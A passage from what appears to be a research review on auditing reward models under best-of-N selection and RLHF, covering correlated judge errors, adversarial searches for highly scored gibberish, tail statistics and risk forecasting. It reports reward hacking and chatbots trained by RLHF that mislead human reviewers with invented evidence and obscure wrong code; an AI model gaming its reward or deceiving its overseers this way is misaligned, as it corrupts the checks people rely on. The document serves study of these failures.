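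To check whether poor uncertainty estimates were to blame, Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the truth. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36, though the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated. They suspected that the ensemble's members were too similar because all came from one pretrained model. Later results from Eisenstein and colleagues fit this explanation.

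None of the more recent methods is clearly the best. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of attaching an uncertainty range to a reward model's score. Two use ensembles, one randomly switches off parts of the network, and one calculates a range for the final layer statistically. When the two answers' ranges don't overlap, the comparison rewards a method for a correct choice and penalises it for a wrong one.

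No method was best in every test. The model's size and starting point mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that left the underlying language model unchanged did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. The tests all used RewardBench, a fixed benchmark, so they don't show whether the uncertainty ranges widen for outputs that optimisation has selected.

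Using models from different companies does not make their errors independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. On RewardBench, they were equivalent to about 2.0.

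Errors were correlated almost as strongly between models from different families (0.39) as between models from the same family (0.44). The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46. Ambiguous sentences may account for part of these correlations, but even on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

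Disagreement still helped predict errors. The majority vote was right on 90.9% of the 319 items where all nine models agreed, and on 63.1% of the 681 where at least one disagreed. Checking only the disputed items would have found about 90% of the majority's errors but required checking 68% of the items. If the models' errors had been independent, unanimous verdicts would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time instead of 9.1%.

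The 9.1% error rate for unanimous verdicts comes from ordinary items, and the rate could be much higher among the winners of best-of-N selection. Selection favours outputs that all the evaluators overrate, because averaging their scores does not remove errors they share.

### Interpreting disagreement at the top

High disagreement on an output proves that some of the evaluators are wrong about it, provided that their scores are on a common scale. For any single output,

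average squared error of the evaluators = disagreement + (error of their average score)²

If four evaluators score an answer 5, 5, 1 and 1, the variance of their scores is 4, so their average squared error is at least 4 whatever the answer's true score. But their average score of 3 could be exactly right. High disagreement is therefore a good reason to label an output, but it isn't enough to conclude that the group overrates it.

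To find out whether errors concentrate at the top, an auditor needs to compare several strengths of selection. If the noise is normally distributed, the other evaluators' scores rise by a constant share of the first evaluator's gain. If that share falls as selection gets stronger, the first evaluator's highest-scored outputs probably have a concentration of errors that the others don't share. If the other evaluators' scores fall outright, the true value has probably fallen at least as far, because selection by the first evaluator usually also favours shared errors, which raise the other scores.

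Low disagreement about an output shows that the errors specific to each evaluator are small, but the evaluators may all be wrong in the same way. If four evaluators all give an answer a score of 3, its true value could be 3 or −3. Low disagreement is even weaker evidence of accuracy when the selection method penalises disagreement, as in the experiments of Coste and colleagues, because the selected outputs will then have low disagreement by design. An auditor should therefore reserve some labels for top-scored outputs on which all the evaluators agree, since only those labels can reveal an error they all share.

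## What does searching for highly scored bad outputs show?

Relabelling outputs and comparing evaluators can only test existing outputs. An optimiser can search for new outputs that are bad but score highly. It changes an output, checks whether the score rises, and builds on the changes that work. Random sampling reaches the same scores more slowly. If scores are normally distributed, the best of a million draws averages 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a billion only 6.1.

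Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, tried both random sampling and optimisation on a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2. Random sequences of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, averaged −3.4, and none outscored GPT-5's answer to the same question. GPT-5's answers averaged 17.5, while nonsense found by optimisation averaged up to 43.8.

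A highly scored output might be excellent, so a search also needs a way to make sure the outputs it finds are bad. The methods differ mainly in how they do this.

### A second reward model as the check

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write responses that one reward model rates highly and another rates poorly. If S₁ is the score from the reward model under attack and S₂ is the score from the other, the attacking model is trained to maximise

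S₁ − λS₂

provided that S₁ is above the average score of ordinary answers to the same prompt. Responses below that threshold earn much less. The weight λ is greater than 1, so a poor rating from the second model counts for more than a high one from the first. With equal weights, the search can settle on responses that both models like to different degrees. In a test with a gold model, equal weights cut the success rate from 93% to 16%.

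The method, called Adv-RM, keeps only responses on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly. Disagreement is a better sign of low quality in the attacking model's responses than in ordinary ones. In the gold-model test, the correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.70 for the attacking model's responses and −0.05 for ordinary ones.

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three leading reward models. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the attacking response above an ordinary one but a judge preferred the ordinary one. Four people judged about 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced them, and two language models also judged the pairs. The last column gives the human verdicts on a chatbot trained normally against the same reward model, but for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

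| Reward model | Adv-RM, people | Adv-RM, DeepSeek R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B | Ordinary training, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The 24% from Llama 405B stands out. Bukharin and colleagues warn that the attacks may also fool language-model judges, and this judge may share the reward model's error because both belong to the Llama family. Without the human judges, this reward model would have looked much more robust than it is.

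Each reward model had its own weakness. One gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation. Attacks on one model mostly failed on the others.

These success rates describe responses that a model learned to write for this purpose, so they don't measure the reward model's error rate on a chatbot's answers. The threshold is also low, since a bad response that scores just above average counts as an error but would almost never win best-of-64 selection. A bad response shows a fault among the highest-scored outputs only if it outscores the best ordinary answers.

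### Outputs that are bad by construction

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) starts from a model trained on reversed preferences, which tends to give harmful answers. At each step, the search takes a few of this model's likely next tokens and picks one that is both probable and highly scored by the reward model. The result should be a harmful answer with a high score. Searching for low scores with a well-behaved model instead produces good answers that the reward model underrates. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check that the answers were still harmful or harmless as intended.

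The search clearly beat simpler methods, such as random edits, at finding underrated good answers. But it did no better than those methods at finding overrated bad answers, which are what matter at the top of the ranking. Letting the search choose from more tokens uncovered more failures but made the text less readable.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a generator that introduces a mistake into a correct reasoning step and tries to get the reward model to accept the flawed step.

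Zhang, Huo and colleagues searched for highly scored text that anyone can recognise as worthless. Their attacking model writes ordinary text, a fixed rule turns it into nonsense by swapping tokens, and the reward model scores the nonsense. Reinforcement learning then trains the attacking model to raise that score. They tried two rules on 100 questions, with eight outputs for each. Against the top-ranked reward model, 97.6% of the outputs under one rule and 100% under the other outscored GPT-5's answer to the same question. Against a second reward model, the figures were 97.9% and 92.9%.

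### A failure that exists may never occur

The usual reply to such findings is that a chatbot would never write these outputs, and Pathmanathan and Huang make this argument about their own method. If the original chatbot doesn't write garbled text, neither best-of-N selection nor training with a KL penalty should produce much of it, so a reward model's high scores for garbled text should do little harm.

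Kwa and colleagues searched for the token sequence that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha would score highest, because random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail. The best one they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for the original chatbot's answers. The chatbot's log-probability for this sequence was −1,339.7, so the chatbot would produce it about once in 10⁵⁸² attempts.

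Suppose a retrained chatbot gives this output in a share α of its answers and otherwise behaves as before. If the output's original probability is q, the KL divergence is approximately

α · log(α/q)

For α = 1%, this is 0.01 × (1,339.7 − 4.6), or about 13.35 nats, the unit of KL divergence when logarithms are natural. The average score rises by 0.01 × (2.24 + 0.33), or about 0.026. Best-of-N selection reaches the same divergence at an N of about 1.7 million, which would raise a normally distributed score by about five standard deviations. Under a KL penalty of strength β, using the sequence increases the penalized objective only if β is below 0.026/13.35, or about 0.002. The objective would not push training towards this output when so many other changes raise the score more per nat.

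The reply is weaker for failures that resemble ordinary text. When Kwa and colleagues added a bonus for the word "the", the model easily learned to exploit it during training, because ordinary answers already vary in how often they use the word and each extra use raised the score. Eisenstein and colleagues' chatbots drifted towards lists, also a familiar format, in the same way. Such failures are usually milder than those a deliberate search finds, but they can affect half of a chatbot's answers.

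Bukharin and colleagues found a similar contrast in their comparison with ordinary training. In the gold-model test, the overtrained chatbot's answers were often still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. On the three leading reward models, people confirmed 18% to 24% of its outputs as failures. Reward models often disagree with people on a quarter of ordinary pairs, so these figures may reflect little more than normal inaccuracy.

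The gibberish results are hard to place on this scale because the search used no KL penalty and depended on a token-swapping rule that no developer would use in training. The search proves that the errors exist and are very large, but not that a chatbot trained in the usual way would find them.

Constraining the search the way training would be constrained can make its findings more relevant. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains an attacking model to score highly while avoiding detection by a second model, with a KL penalty for straying from plausible text. If that penalty is as strong as the one developers plan to use in training, their training could also reach whatever outputs the search finds.

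The reply also fails when outsiders write the outputs. If a reward model ranks posts or job applications, it doesn't matter how rarely a chatbot would write a given text, because anyone who gains from a high score can run the search themselves.

### Retraining on the finds

Removing the failures found by a search can also help ordinary optimisation, which suggests that those failures are relevant to it. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the reward model's training data, each marking an ordinary answer as better than one found by the search, and retrained the reward model from scratch. They then searched for failures in the new model and repeated the process. Chatbots trained against the resulting reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against a conventional one. In the gold-model test, the highest gold score rose only slightly, and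 the main benefit was that the score fell less afterwards.

This suggests that at least some of the bad outputs found by searching resemble errors that ordinary training reaches. The evidence isn't conclusive, because adding answers to unrelated questions as bad examples also worked quite well. Adding more than about 1,000 attacking examples made results worse, possibly because the examples were too alike. The whole procedure took three times as much computing as ordinary training.

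*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) similarly reports that chatbots trained with adversarially trained reward models stayed closer to the original model, and that a language-model judge preferred their answers. However, the strongest version of the adversarial training made the reward model worse at predicting preferences on held-out data.

Pathmanathan and Huang's retrained reward models were generally more robust to padded, repetitive and misspelt text, though slightly less robust to changes in capitalisation. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one data set and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With 512 test pairs, these drops could be due to chance. These results required retraining on all the data. Fine-tuning the existing reward model on the failures alone reduced its accuracy to 51.5%, about the same as guessing.

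### From a find to a rate

Confirming that a highly scored output is bad proves that the proxy makes an error, but doesn't show how often that error matters. To estimate that, an auditor has to work out how often the chatbot produces outputs of the same kind.

A language model can calculate the probability of any exact text, but that probability is usually far too low to be a useful estimate of how often the failure occurs. Many different answers lack punctuation, and each one is extremely unlikely even if such answers are fairly common as a group. The auditor therefore needs to describe the failure in a way that a program can check, then count how many of the chatbot's ordinary answers match.

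Suppose a search finds that a reward model overrates answers without punctuation. The auditor generates 10,000 ordinary answers, and a program finds four without punctuation, so experts need to label only those four. They confirm that all four are bad, and the reward model scores each one above every normal answer to the same question. The estimated rate of such answers is 0.04%, with a 95% interval of about 0.01% to 0.10%. At the estimated rate, best-of-N selection would pick such an answer 2.5% of the time at N = 64 and 33% at N = 1,000. Across the interval, the figure at N = 1,000 ranges from about 10% to 64%.

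If none of the 10,000 answers matched, the rate would be below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. Such answers could then affect up to 1.9% of selections at N = 64 and up to 26% at N = 1,000. A tighter bound requires more samples or a statistical estimate of rare events.

The result applies only to the chatbot that wrote the answers. Reinforcement learning can make a rare kind of answer common, so the auditor should repeat the count at several points during training. A rise in the rate is a warning even before these answers start to get the highest scores. The count also covers only the kind of failure described, and a reward model may have many others.

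### When a search finds nothing

A failed search is weak evidence that a reward model is sound. In their gold-model test, Bukharin and colleagues also tried two older attacks, replacing words with synonyms and rewriting the answer in another style. They counted a strict success when the reward model scored a response above average but the gold model scored it about two or more standard deviations below average. Neither older attack had a strict success, even with 50 attempts per prompt. Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 test prompts against the same reward model, which an auditor with only the older attacks would have concluded was robust.

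Adv-RM stopped finding highly scored bad outputs after two rounds of retraining the reward model. That is limited reassurance too, because the retraining used examples from the same search. Adv-RM also can't detect an error that its two reward models share.

A search with even small restrictions can miss a large fault. When Zhang, Huo and colleagues cut their nonsense outputs short, the average score stayed below GPT-5's at every length up to 1,792 tokens. At the full 2,048 tokens, it rose from about 7 to above 30. Kwa and colleagues caution that they searched only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so they could not rule out much higher scores elsewhere.

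An auditor can test how well a search finds faults by planting one. For example, they could train a copy of the reward model to overrate answers that mention a certain colour, then check whether the search finds this. If the search misses the planted fault, its failure to find others is very weak evidence that none exist. Finding the planted fault is some evidence that the search would find others of similar size and kind.

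### Stress tests on ordinary text

A stress test changes a surface feature of an answer, such as its length or tone, while keeping the content fixed. Any resulting change in score is an error. The test needs few new labels, because the auditor already knows which answers are correct.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models this way. To test the effect of length, it compared an incorrect answer to grade-school mathematics problems with two correct ones, a concise version of about 171 words and a padded version of about 477. Padding affected whether the correct answer scored higher than the incorrect one for all five models, though it should not have. An older model was biased towards padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, were biased against padding and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above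 a padded correct one.

Fein and colleagues also added a short expression of doubt to some answers. When the correct answer included it, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When the answer was wrong, all five models scored the confident version higher. Fein and colleagues argue that a wrong answer should score higher if it includes doubt. They also found that scores depended on the order of the answers and on how closely the text resembled a particular language model's style.

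They could reduce the biases involving length, doubt and order without retraining the reward model. They compared the model's internal activations on answers with and without each feature, took the average difference as a direction, and removed that direction from the activations before the model calculated its score. This did not noticeably reduce accuracy on RewardBench 2. It worked less well for style and sycophancy, the tendency to reward agreement with the user.

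One of the five was the top-ranked reward model that Zhang, Huo and colleagues fooled with gibberish. The gibberish error is far larger, but the preference for confident wrong answers is probably more dangerous in best-of-N selection, because chatbots regularly produce both confident and hesitant answers to the same question.

A stress test measures how much a feature, such as unjustified confidence, changes the score, but not whether it affects which answers win. An auditor can check this by comparing how often the feature appears among the winners and among random answers to the same questions. If unjustified confidence is no more common among the winners, the bias has little effect on selection at that N. If it becomes more common among the winners as N grows, the auditor should label the winners that show it first.

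## What can be inferred without labels or beyond the tested range?

Scores are far easier to obtain than labels, so a developer can collect millions of them. Heavy-tailed errors can undo the gains from selection, so being able to recognise them from the scores alone would be useful.

### Measuring the tail of the scores

The Hill estimator measures how heavy a tail is from the K highest scores. Suppose that the share of scores above s falls in proportion to s^(−1/κ). A larger κ then means a heavier tail, and a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom has κ = 1/3. With the scores sorted so that s₁ is the highest, the estimate is

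κ̂ = (1/K) Σ log(sᵢ / s_(K+1)), summed over i = 1 to K

If the three highest scores are 8, 4 and 3 and the next is 2, then κ̂ is the average of log 4, log 2 and log 1.5, or 0.83.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) describes the trade-off in choosing K. A larger K reduces the noise but includes ordinary scores that don't follow the power law. The standard error is about κ/√K, so with ten scores it is about a third of κ.

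The estimator has two other weaknesses. First, it gives a positive number even when the tail is light. For 30,000 draws from a standard normal distribution and K = 100, it averages about 0.10, although the correct value is 0. Analysts therefore plot κ̂ for many values of K and look for a flat stretch, which a heavy tail should produce. Second, the estimate depends on the scale's zero point, which is arbitrary for a reward model. Adding 10 to every score in the small example lowers κ̂ from 0.83 to 0.21 without changing which answer scores highest.

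Quantile plots avoid the second problem. A normal probability plot shows the sorted scores against the values expected from a normal sample of the same size. Normal scores form a straight line, and a heavier upper tail bends the line upwards. An exponential probability plot uses an exponential distribution instead, so the line bends down for tails lighter than exponential and keeps getting steeper for heavy ones. The log-survival plot, which shows the logarithm of the share of scores above each level, is the exponential plot with its axes swapped.

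Kwa and colleagues applied the Hill estimator and both quantile plots to two reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat.

The small model's scores for random tokens looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's scores for texts that Llama wrote. For Llama's texts, the exponential plot bent down and the Hill estimate never stabilized. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They were heavier-tailed than a normal distribution, and the exponential plot had an outlier at the top. The Hill estimate stayed near 0.20 over part of its range, which would match a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, but it fluctuated elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the results for Llama's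 texts because developers start from a chatbot, not random tokens.

### Light-tailed scores and heavy-tailed errors

If errors are independent of true value and have a heavy upper tail, the scores must have one too. Light-tailed scores therefore rule out that kind of error, at least over the range sampled. They don't rule out heavy-tailed errors that depend on true value, because the score is the sum of the two, and an extreme error and an extreme true value can cancel. Kwa and colleagues mention this possibility but consider it unusual.

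Errors with a much heavier tail than the scores may be less unusual when some answers do great harm. Suppose one answer in 10,000 gives advice with a true value of −1,000, and the reward model scores it 3 because it reads well. The error is 1,003, but a score of 3 looks ordinary. The scores could follow a normal distribution exactly while the errors had a very heavy tail.

Selection can also do worse than random choice when the errors are light-tailed. This happened in the simulations where normally distributed errors varied more for bad answers than for good ones.

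For right-or-wrong tasks, Gui and colleagues suggest a log-survival plot that uses only wrong answers. Because the true value of these answers is 0, the plot shows the tail of the errors directly. It requires labels to identify the wrong answers, and many answers per question. Gui and colleagues did not attempt it on the public data, which had only 32 answers per question.

### Two methods that use only scores

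Yano and colleagues built a stopping rule on n*, their estimate of the number of answers at which the highest-scored wrong answer overtakes the highest-scored right one. As a chatbot drafts answers to a question, the rule fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores so far. It treats the component with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the incorrect ones, and calculates n* from their means and standard deviations. The chatbot stops once it has drafted at least 32 answers, the component with the lower mean has the larger standard deviation, and the number of answers has reached the estimated n*.

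They tested the rule on a collection with 10,000 answers per problem, covering 2,878 problem-chatbot pairs in mathematics and programming. The main results are for RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, a reward model with which accuracy fell especially often as N grew. On the data sets where accuracy fell, the rule picked correct answers more often than ordinary best-of-N selection and needed far fewer drafts. Where accuracy kept rising, stopping early didn't improve it. Any sensible fixed limit on N would also have helped where accuracy fell, so the improvement doesn't show that the estimates of n* were accurate.

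There are two reasons to doubt them. Estimates of n* can differ by many orders of magnitude even with 100 labels in each group, and the rule must also infer the groups. A mixture fit also finds two components even when there is only one kind of answer. Starling's scores for Llama's texts had a longer tail on the low side. Fitting two normal curves to such scores tends to produce a wide component at low scores and a narrow one at high scores, which the rule treats as a sign of danger.

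Best-of-Tails doesn't limit the number of answers but changes how strongly selection favours the highest scores. It puts the scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to

[1 + (α − 1) r/λ]^(1/(α − 1))

where r is the answer's score, λ sets the overall strength and α lies between 1 and 2. As α approaches 1, the weight becomes exp(r/λ). At α = 2 it is 1 + r/λ, which is much gentler. With λ = 0.1, an answer scoring 1 is about 22,000 times as likely to be picked as one scoring 0 under the exponential weight, but only 11 times as likely under the linear one.

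To set α for each question, the method applies the Hill estimator to 1/(1 − r), which is large for scores close to the maximum, and calculates

α = 1 + κ̂/(κ̂ + κ₀)

In the main experiments, κ₀ is the median estimate over all questions, so a typical question gets α = 1.5. Hsu and colleagues call a large κ̂ a heavy tail, but in their set-up it means many answers score close to the maximum, not that a few score far above the rest.

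They compared the methods on school mathematics, competition mathematics and multiple-choice science, with three chatbots, four reward models and N up to 1,024. The true value under ordinary best-of-N selection typically rose and then fell. Linear weights prevented the fall, but the true value levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached a higher peak than linear weights and avoided most of the later decline. How much these differences matter depends on the reward model. Gui and colleagues used mostly newer reward models that saw both question and answer, and found no clear fall on similar mathematics problems up to N = 256.

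The theory behind Best-of-Tails gives an upper bound on how far the selected answers fall short of the best possible. This bound depends on the proxy's average squared error over all of the chatbot's answers, which is the same whether the errors lie at the top of the ranking or the bottom. The method therefore hedges against errors but does not detect them. Its setting is also noisy when N is small, because the Hill estimate uses only about √N scores. At N = 64, the standard error is about 35% of κ. Hsu and colleagues warn about samples below 50 and about scores that form several clusters.

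### Why the same scores can fit opposite truths

When Gui and colleagues compared warning signs, the spread of the top scores was a poor predictor of where a limit on N would help (AUC 0.355, 95% interval 0.133 to 0.589). The interval includes 0.5, so the spread may be no worse than guessing, but it is clearly worse than the labelled tail excess. The comparison did not test the stopping rule or Best-of-Tails, which needs a known maximum score that those reward models don't have.

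The result is poor because detection depends on how common top scores are among correct answers relative to incorrect ones, and the scores alone show only the two groups combined. Any division of that total into two groups fits the scores equally well.

Suppose 98% of a chatbot's answers have scores around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the other 2% form a cluster around 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Half of the ordinary answers are correct. The answers in the cluster might all be correct, or they might all be wrong and exploit a fault in the reward model. Best-of-N selection with N = 100 picks an answer from the cluster about 87% of the time. The selected answer is therefore correct 93% of the time in the first case and 7% in the second, although the scores are the same in both.

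The stopping rule of Yano and colleagues would do the same thing in both cases. After drawing enough answers to fit the cluster, it would treat the cluster as the correct answers and estimate n* at exp(32), or about 80 trillion. It would therefore keep drawing until the budget ran out, which is right in one case and disastrous in the other. Yano and colleagues acknowledge that the rule needs scores that separate right answers from wrong ones, with the right ones higher on average, but checking this requires labels.

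An odd score distribution still helps in deciding what to label first, because a few labels from the cluster would distinguish these two cases.

### Forecasting from the largest observed values

Labels remove this ambiguity within the range they cover. Inference beyond that range requires an assumption about how the tail continues, which extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, can provide. If the distribution of the highest of n independent draws, shifted and rescaled as n grows, settles into a stable shape, that shape belongs to one of three families. Normal and exponential tails lead to the Gumbel family, power-law tails to the Fréchet family, and many distributions with an upper limit to the Weibull family. A forecaster can therefore fit a simple curve to the highest observations and extend it, without modelling the rest of the data.

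Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this idea to predict how often chatbots would do harmful things after release. They start from a query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a response to it shows the harmful behaviour. From a small set of test queries, they forecast the largest p among a much larger number n:

1. Convert each p to ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
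2. Take the ten highest values of ψ and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries at or above it.
3. Fit a straight line, which is the shape a Gumbel-type tail approaches.
4. Read off the ψ at which the line reaches a share of 1/n, and convert it back to a probability.

Suppose that among 1,000 test queries the tenth-highest p is 0.0001 and the highest is 0.01, and that the line passes through both. Each tenfold reduction in the share then halves −log p, which is the same as taking the square root of p. The forecast for the highest p is therefore 0.1 among 10,000 queries and about 0.32 among 100,000.

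In the main test, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The queries asked four language models how to make 19 dangerous substances, and p was the probability of one specific harmful answer. Forecasts from the tail missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.4 for a normal curve fitted to all the values of ψ. The tail forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, while forecasts from the normal curve were too low in 72%. These results support fitting the tail separately, but a typical error of a factor of about 50 is too large for setting a precise limit.

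The method did better at predicting how common dangerous queries would be, meaning queries whose p exceeds a threshold that no test query had reached. Its average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the normal curve. In further tests of total risk, the forecasts extended to 500,000 queries.

These results concern rare behaviour, but a developer could apply them to proxy errors by defining the behaviour as "best-of-64 selection returns a seriously wrong answer". Each question then has its own probability of producing such an answer, and the method would forecast the highest such probability among 100,000 questions. This requires that the later questions come from the same distribution as the test questions, that the ten highest values already lie in the part of the tail where the line is straight, and that the chatbot, the reward model and N all stay the same.

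The method also needs many labels. When Jones and colleagues could not calculate p directly, they sampled 100 to 500 responses per query and searched them for a keyword. If experts had to label 100 responses to each of 1,000 questions, they would need to produce 100,000 labels, so the method suits tasks where responses can be checked automatically.

Forecasting what happens at a larger N is harder still. Extreme value theory can predict how high the top score will go, but not the true value of the output that gets it. That value depends on how score and true value are related among the highest-scored outputs, and a fit to the scores alone contains no information about that relationship.

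### Producing the rare outputs deliberately

A developer can also estimate the risk of rarer outputs by sampling in a way that makes them more common, then correcting the estimate for that change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) does this for harmful responses, which ordinary sampling is slow to find. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave only its most likely response, but with 74.0% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts.

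They altered the chatbot's internal activations to make harmful responses more frequent, sampled from this altered version, and weighted each response by how much less likely the original was to write it. If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of response x under the original and the altered chatbot, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k samples is

(1/k) Σ h(x) · p(x)/q(x)

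Suppose the original chatbot gives a harmful response once in 10,000 attempts. There is a 95% chance that 500 ordinary samples contain none. If the altered chatbot gives a harmful response in 20% of attempts, 500 of its samples contain about 100. With an average weight of 0.0005, those 100 give an estimated rate for the original of 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or one in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They found that rewording a request in harmless-looking ways could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is unreliable for others. They used extreme value theory to extend their estimates to new requests.

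The same method could measure a proxy's error rate among its highest-scored outputs. A developer could nudge the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly, label some of those above a threshold, and reweight the results to reflect how often the original chatbot would give each answer. The error rate above the threshold is the estimated share of all answers that are both wrong and above it, divided by the estimated share of all answers that are above it. With the threshold set at the top 0.01% of scores, this would cover best-of-N selection with an N of roughly 10,000. It would also address the objection that adversarial searches find failures the chatbot would never produce, because such answers would get a weight of almost zero.

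For this to work, the developer needs the exact probability of each answer under both versions of the chatbot. Companies that sell access to a model often don't reveal these probabilities. The altered version must also be able to write every answer that the original can. Angell and colleagues ensured this by mixing some of the original's probabilities into the altered version's. But if the altered version rarely produces a certain kind of failure, most estimates will still be too low, and an occasional one will be far too high.

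The labels also have to be extremely accurate. If the true rate is one in 10,000 and an automatic judge wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, the estimate will be about 11 times too high, no matter how many samples are used.

### The limit on what a pool can certify

Any test covers outputs only up to some level of rarity, and Gui and colleagues proved that good results within that range can't guarantee good results beyond it. They compare two reward models. The first has normally distributed errors that are independent of quality. The second is identical, except that each answer has a small probability η of getting a heavy-tailed error instead.

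The earlier bound for rare scoring errors implies that the expected true values of their winners differ by at most Nη times the range of true values. With η = 1/100,000, the difference is at most 1% of the range for every N up to 1,000, which is too small for an audit with a few hundred labels to detect.

As N grows without limit, the heavy-tailed component of the second reward model supplies nearly all the most extreme scores, so the true value of the highest-scored output returns to the overall average. With the first reward model, that value approaches the maximum. Halving η doubles the range of N over which the two models are guaranteed to look alike.

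Larger samples extend this limit but don't remove it. The mathematics pool of Gui and colleagues had 256 answers to each of 500 problems, or 128,000 in total, and would contain about one heavy-tailed error at this rate. The 16,000 Llama texts that Kwa and colleagues scored would have an 85% chance of containing none. If there were one, it might appear as a single outlier at the end of a quantile plot, which is hard to tell from chance. A forecast from the ten highest of 1,000 observations would almost always miss the component too, because its line would reflect only the common errors.

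A developer can rule out such a fall by assuming that all errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, but can't use a pool of n answers to confirm this for errors much rarer than one in n. Gui and colleagues therefore advise against extending a rising curve beyond the number of answers tested. Following this advice usually means giving up little improvement. In the running example, where the noise is normal, going from 1,000 answers to 10,000 would raise the winner's true value only from 2.29 to 2.72.

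## What if the source of truth is wrong about the same outputs?

An audit that compares top-scored outputs with ordinary ones assumes that labels are equally reliable for both. This assumption is doubtful when people supply the labels and the proxy is a reward model trained on human judgements. If the reward model scores answers too highly because they sound confident, a human reviewer may overrate the same answers.

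Suppose 60% of a chatbot's answers are right, both overall and among its top-scored answers, so selecting by score doesn't improve accuracy. Reviewers approve 90% of right answers in both groups. They approve 41% of wrong answers in an ordinary sample, but 65% of wrong answers at the top, because those are more persuasive. They will then approve 70% of the ordinary answers and 80% of the top-scored ones, and the audit will show a false gain of ten points.

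Knowing that reviewers make mistakes isn't enough to correct this. If reviewers approve a share a of all answers, a share t of right ones and a share f of wrong ones, the true share of right answers is

(a − f) / (t − f)

With f = 0.65, the formula gives the correct 60% for the top-scored answers. With the f = 0.41 measured on ordinary answers, it gives 80%, the same as with no correction. The auditor therefore needs to know how often reviewers approve wrong answers of the kind that selection favours.

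### People misled by optimised answers

The rates of 41% and 65% come from an experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a chatbot's wrong answers harder to spot. The experiment used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, the chatbot answered questions about long stories by picking one of two answers and arguing for it. In the other, it wrote short programs, which counted as correct if they passed a full set of tests, 34 per problem on average.

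Wen, Zhong and colleagues recruited 35 experienced readers and ten students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per question and the students had ten minutes per program. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general chat preferences.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
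|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, so an audit that relied on these reviewers would have reported an improvement that didn't exist. The last column covers only cases where the chatbot was wrong both before and after training, so easier or harder questions can't explain the rise.

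Carelessness doesn't explain it either, because reviewers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The trained chatbot's wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed all of the three to five tests a reviewer wrote. On the stories, it invented or cherry-picked evidence more convincingly. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained chatbots on true correctness instead, the chatbots' wrong outputs misled reviewers far less often.

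The programming reward shows how an auditor could approve a bad proxy. A pilot study had found that reviewers typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the reward during training was whether a program passed the two simplest tests in the full set. This reward correlated with reviewers' verdicts at 0.59, while passing the full set correlated with them at only 0.49. An auditor who validated both against the reviewers would have concluded that the two simple tests were the better measure.

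### The dispute over the cause

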